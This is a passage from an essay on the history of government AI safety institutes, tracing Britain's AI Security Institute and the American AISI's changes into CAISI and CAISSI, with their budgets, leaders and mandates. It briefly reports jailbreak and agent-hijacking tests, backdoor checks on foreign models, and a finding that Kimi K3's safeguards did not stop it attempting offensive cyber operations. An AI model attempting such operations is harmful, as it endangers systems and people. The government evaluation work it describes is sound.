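These tests are the best evidence that the week of the summit did not start a serious rivalry. Two American companies let the British government examine unreleased models alongside the US government, which *Politico* had doubted would be easy. But neither government's institute had the power to stop a dangerous release.

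The United States continued to seek the leading role. Raimondo launched an international network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and her department arranged to host its first meeting in San Francisco that November, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The network included Britain, so the United States was leading by cooperating with the British institute, much as Harris had proposed.

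### Britain's new name and the two budgets

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. These risks included the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

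This narrowed the institute's remit, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's first subjects. It also moved Britain away from the definition Harris had argued for in London. The institute still covered some present harms, including fraud and sexual abuse, but its stated focus no longer included her example of biased facial recognition.

Britain's AI Security Institute remains much better funded than CAISSI, its American counterpart. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before release. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Gill's warning that British influence might have peaked in 2023 may still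 be right about diplomacy, but Britain has kept its early lead in funding government safety testing.

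## The institute Harris announced and its renaming as CAISI

CAISI has a weak legal basis and a small budget. The Biden administration created US AISI by executive action as a unit of NIST, and Congress passed no law defining its tasks or powers. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, and a later president or commerce secretary could rename or redirect it without asking Congress.

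### The 2023 mandate

The White House fact sheet gave the institute the job of putting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice. It would write guidelines and benchmarks for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, and test systems itself, including by red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators who were considering rules or enforcement on:

- proof that a human made a piece of content
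- watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that others can identify it
- harmful algorithmic discrimination
- transparency
- AI that preserves privacy

The White House also wanted the institute to help train a workforce, exchange research with its planned British counterpart, and work with experts from civil society, universities and industry. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the institute would also provide environments where researchers could test emerging risks.

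The institute's mandate covered discrimination and privacy, which are part of Harris's "full spectrum" of AI risks, but only as subjects for guidance. Other agencies would handle any enforcement.

### First money, first director and the company agreements

The institute received an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki entry. According to the same entry, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, Elham Tabassi was chief technology officer, and the institute's consortium had more than 280 organizations by December 2024. A wiki is weak evidence for a budget, but Kelly's role is confirmed by *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from the software trade association SIIA that addresses her as executive director. The letter commented on the institute's first draft of guidance on how developers should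 manage the risk that people will misuse their most powerful models.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The joint tests with Britain followed within months. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company. The agreements were also voluntary, unlike the reporting duty in Biden's executive order.

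### From January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the new order as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. That description is stronger than the order itself, which demanded a review. The institute itself did not regulate anyone, and it kept its name for another four months.

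On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He gave no example. The complaint does not describe the institute well, because companies were free to ignore its standards.

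The department also listed six tasks for CAISI, which differ from the 2023 mandate as follows:

| | US AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST | NIST |
| Testing | Dangerous capabilities, with red-teaming | Capabilities that may threaten national security, especially "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | For regulators, on subjects including watermarking, discrimination, transparency and privacy | For industry, on the security of AI systems and on voluntary standards |
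| Outside partners | Civil society, universities and industry | Industry, as its main point of contact in government |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and track international competition |
| Other governments | Share information and research with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure US dominance of international standards |

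CAISI stayed within NIST and kept its testing role. Making voluntary agreements with developers, which was not in the fact sheet, became an official task. Discrimination, privacy, transparency, watermarking and civil society were dropped from the list, and the word "safety" appeared only in references to the old name.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" probably also moved CAISI away from loss of human control, which was harder to demonstrate in 2025 than a model's ability to find software flaws. But the department introduced its three examples with "such as", so it did not exclude loss of control.

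### Whether the change was more than a new name

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the remaining work on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough money and authority. His group wanted the institute to survive, so it had an interest in stressing continuity.

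Carvao (2025) saw the removal of "safety" from the institute's name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". In his view, the government was replacing an approach built on long-term risk reduction and public accountability with one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

CAISI's technical work supports Carson, because its guidance on testing could have come from an institute with "safety" in its name. CAISI also made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it kept publishing on how to test. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft meant to make automated benchmark tests of language models more valid, open and reproducible, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A companion document advises evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyze results, according to NIST.

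The choice of systems to evaluate supports Carvao's view. US AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, whereas CAISI's best-known evaluations are of Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's in 2025. In a letter about the center, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites the announcement of that first evaluation, titled "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks". CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026.

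CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses testing to track competition with China. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyberattacks and defense. By these measures, it was about six months behind American models overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

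CAISI also tested whether attackers could jailbreak GLM-5.2 or hijack an AI agent built on it by diverting the agent from its user's task. The model appeared potentially more robust against both than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, according to NIST (2026). However, people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Evaluators who only wanted to discredit Chinese products would probably not have published the favorable finding, so the competitive purpose does not seem to have corrupted the testing.

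The purpose itself is plain from slides that Andrew Kane, CAISI's chief of staff, presented in March 2026. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the center:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Carson was right about the testers' daily work, and Carvao was right about what the government wanted from it. The change of purpose matters more for Harris's argument, because nothing in CAISI's June 2025 tasks or March 2026 focus areas would lead it to examine a faulty healthcare algorithm or a biased face-matching tool.

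### The June 2026 order and classified testing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. He had canceled a stricter version more than a week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks helped keep the scheme voluntary and shorten the testing period to 30 days, a source told Axios.

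Under the order, agencies first develop classified benchmarks to measure a model's cyber capabilities and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer of a covered model to give it up to 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive access. The order set a deadline of 1 August for both the benchmarks and the voluntary framework.

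Klare reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Accounts of NIST's role differ. Axios lists it among the agencies developing the benchmarks, while the Congressional Research Service lists it only for a separate task, a framework for companies to disclose their models. CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so on either account the most sensitive cyber testing was moving towards more secretive and more powerful agencies.

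The White House also did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to a CNBC report summarized in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

The public cannot check the center's role in the new scheme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents.

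The same summer, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government could evidently restrict a model without CAISI, which has no legal power of its own.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The Hill, as summarized by PYMNTS, attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic.

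His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson called it a resignation and gave no reason, and The Hill reported that the job had always been temporary. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), citing public reporting, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence of an ouster is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. The center still had no permanent leader in early November.

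In May, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The deletion made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies had agreed to, but it doesn't show that the agreements ended.

### What the center stopped publishing

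In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new order, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal* article and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

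On 30 June Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026), he argued that its research helps American companies that develop models and benchmarks. His argument was about competitiveness, which suggests that the center had gained some defenders because of its newer purpose.

The halt was not complete. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, several weeks after the reported instruction. By mid-August Khanna had quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

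Khanna objected, however, that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The Commerce Department had made "malign foreign influence" one of CAISI's tasks only a year before. Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

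The center has continued to publish guidance on methods, including advice on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. In November 2026 it released a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Associated Press's statement on ABC News in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

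Uplift matters a great deal for biological weapons, where the danger depends on how much a model helps someone who would otherwise fail. But a guide to measuring uplift doesn't assess any particular model. Readers of the center's recent work can learn how to run a good test, but they can't see the results for the newest American models, which would tell them more about the risks they face.

### The House bill

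On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, about twice the center's current budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

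Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to delay the bill. Obernolte expected the right figure to become clearer before the bill reached the House floor.

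A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or change its purpose, but Congress would still have to appropriate money for it each year. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more funding and support for the center, which suggests that at least one large developer does not see it as a threat.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The center received a different name from the one in Obernolte's bill. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the new term is "Super Intelligence" and that the order applies across the executive branch. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

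NIST had updated its general web page on AI with the new term by the following afternoon. The page dates from 2017 and now appears as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name.

Unlike Lutnick's renaming, which came with a new purpose, the change to "Super Intelligence" altered little besides the vocabulary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out almost exactly the six tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the center will now work with "NIST staff", where the earlier text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the center now studies superintelligence as AI researchers usually use the term, for a system far more capable than people.

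Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, a less visible change that may matter more. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

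Recent events support the critics, since the White House removed a director and reportedly halted publication before the new arrangement. Influence would also benefit the public less if the center's findings stayed secret. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.
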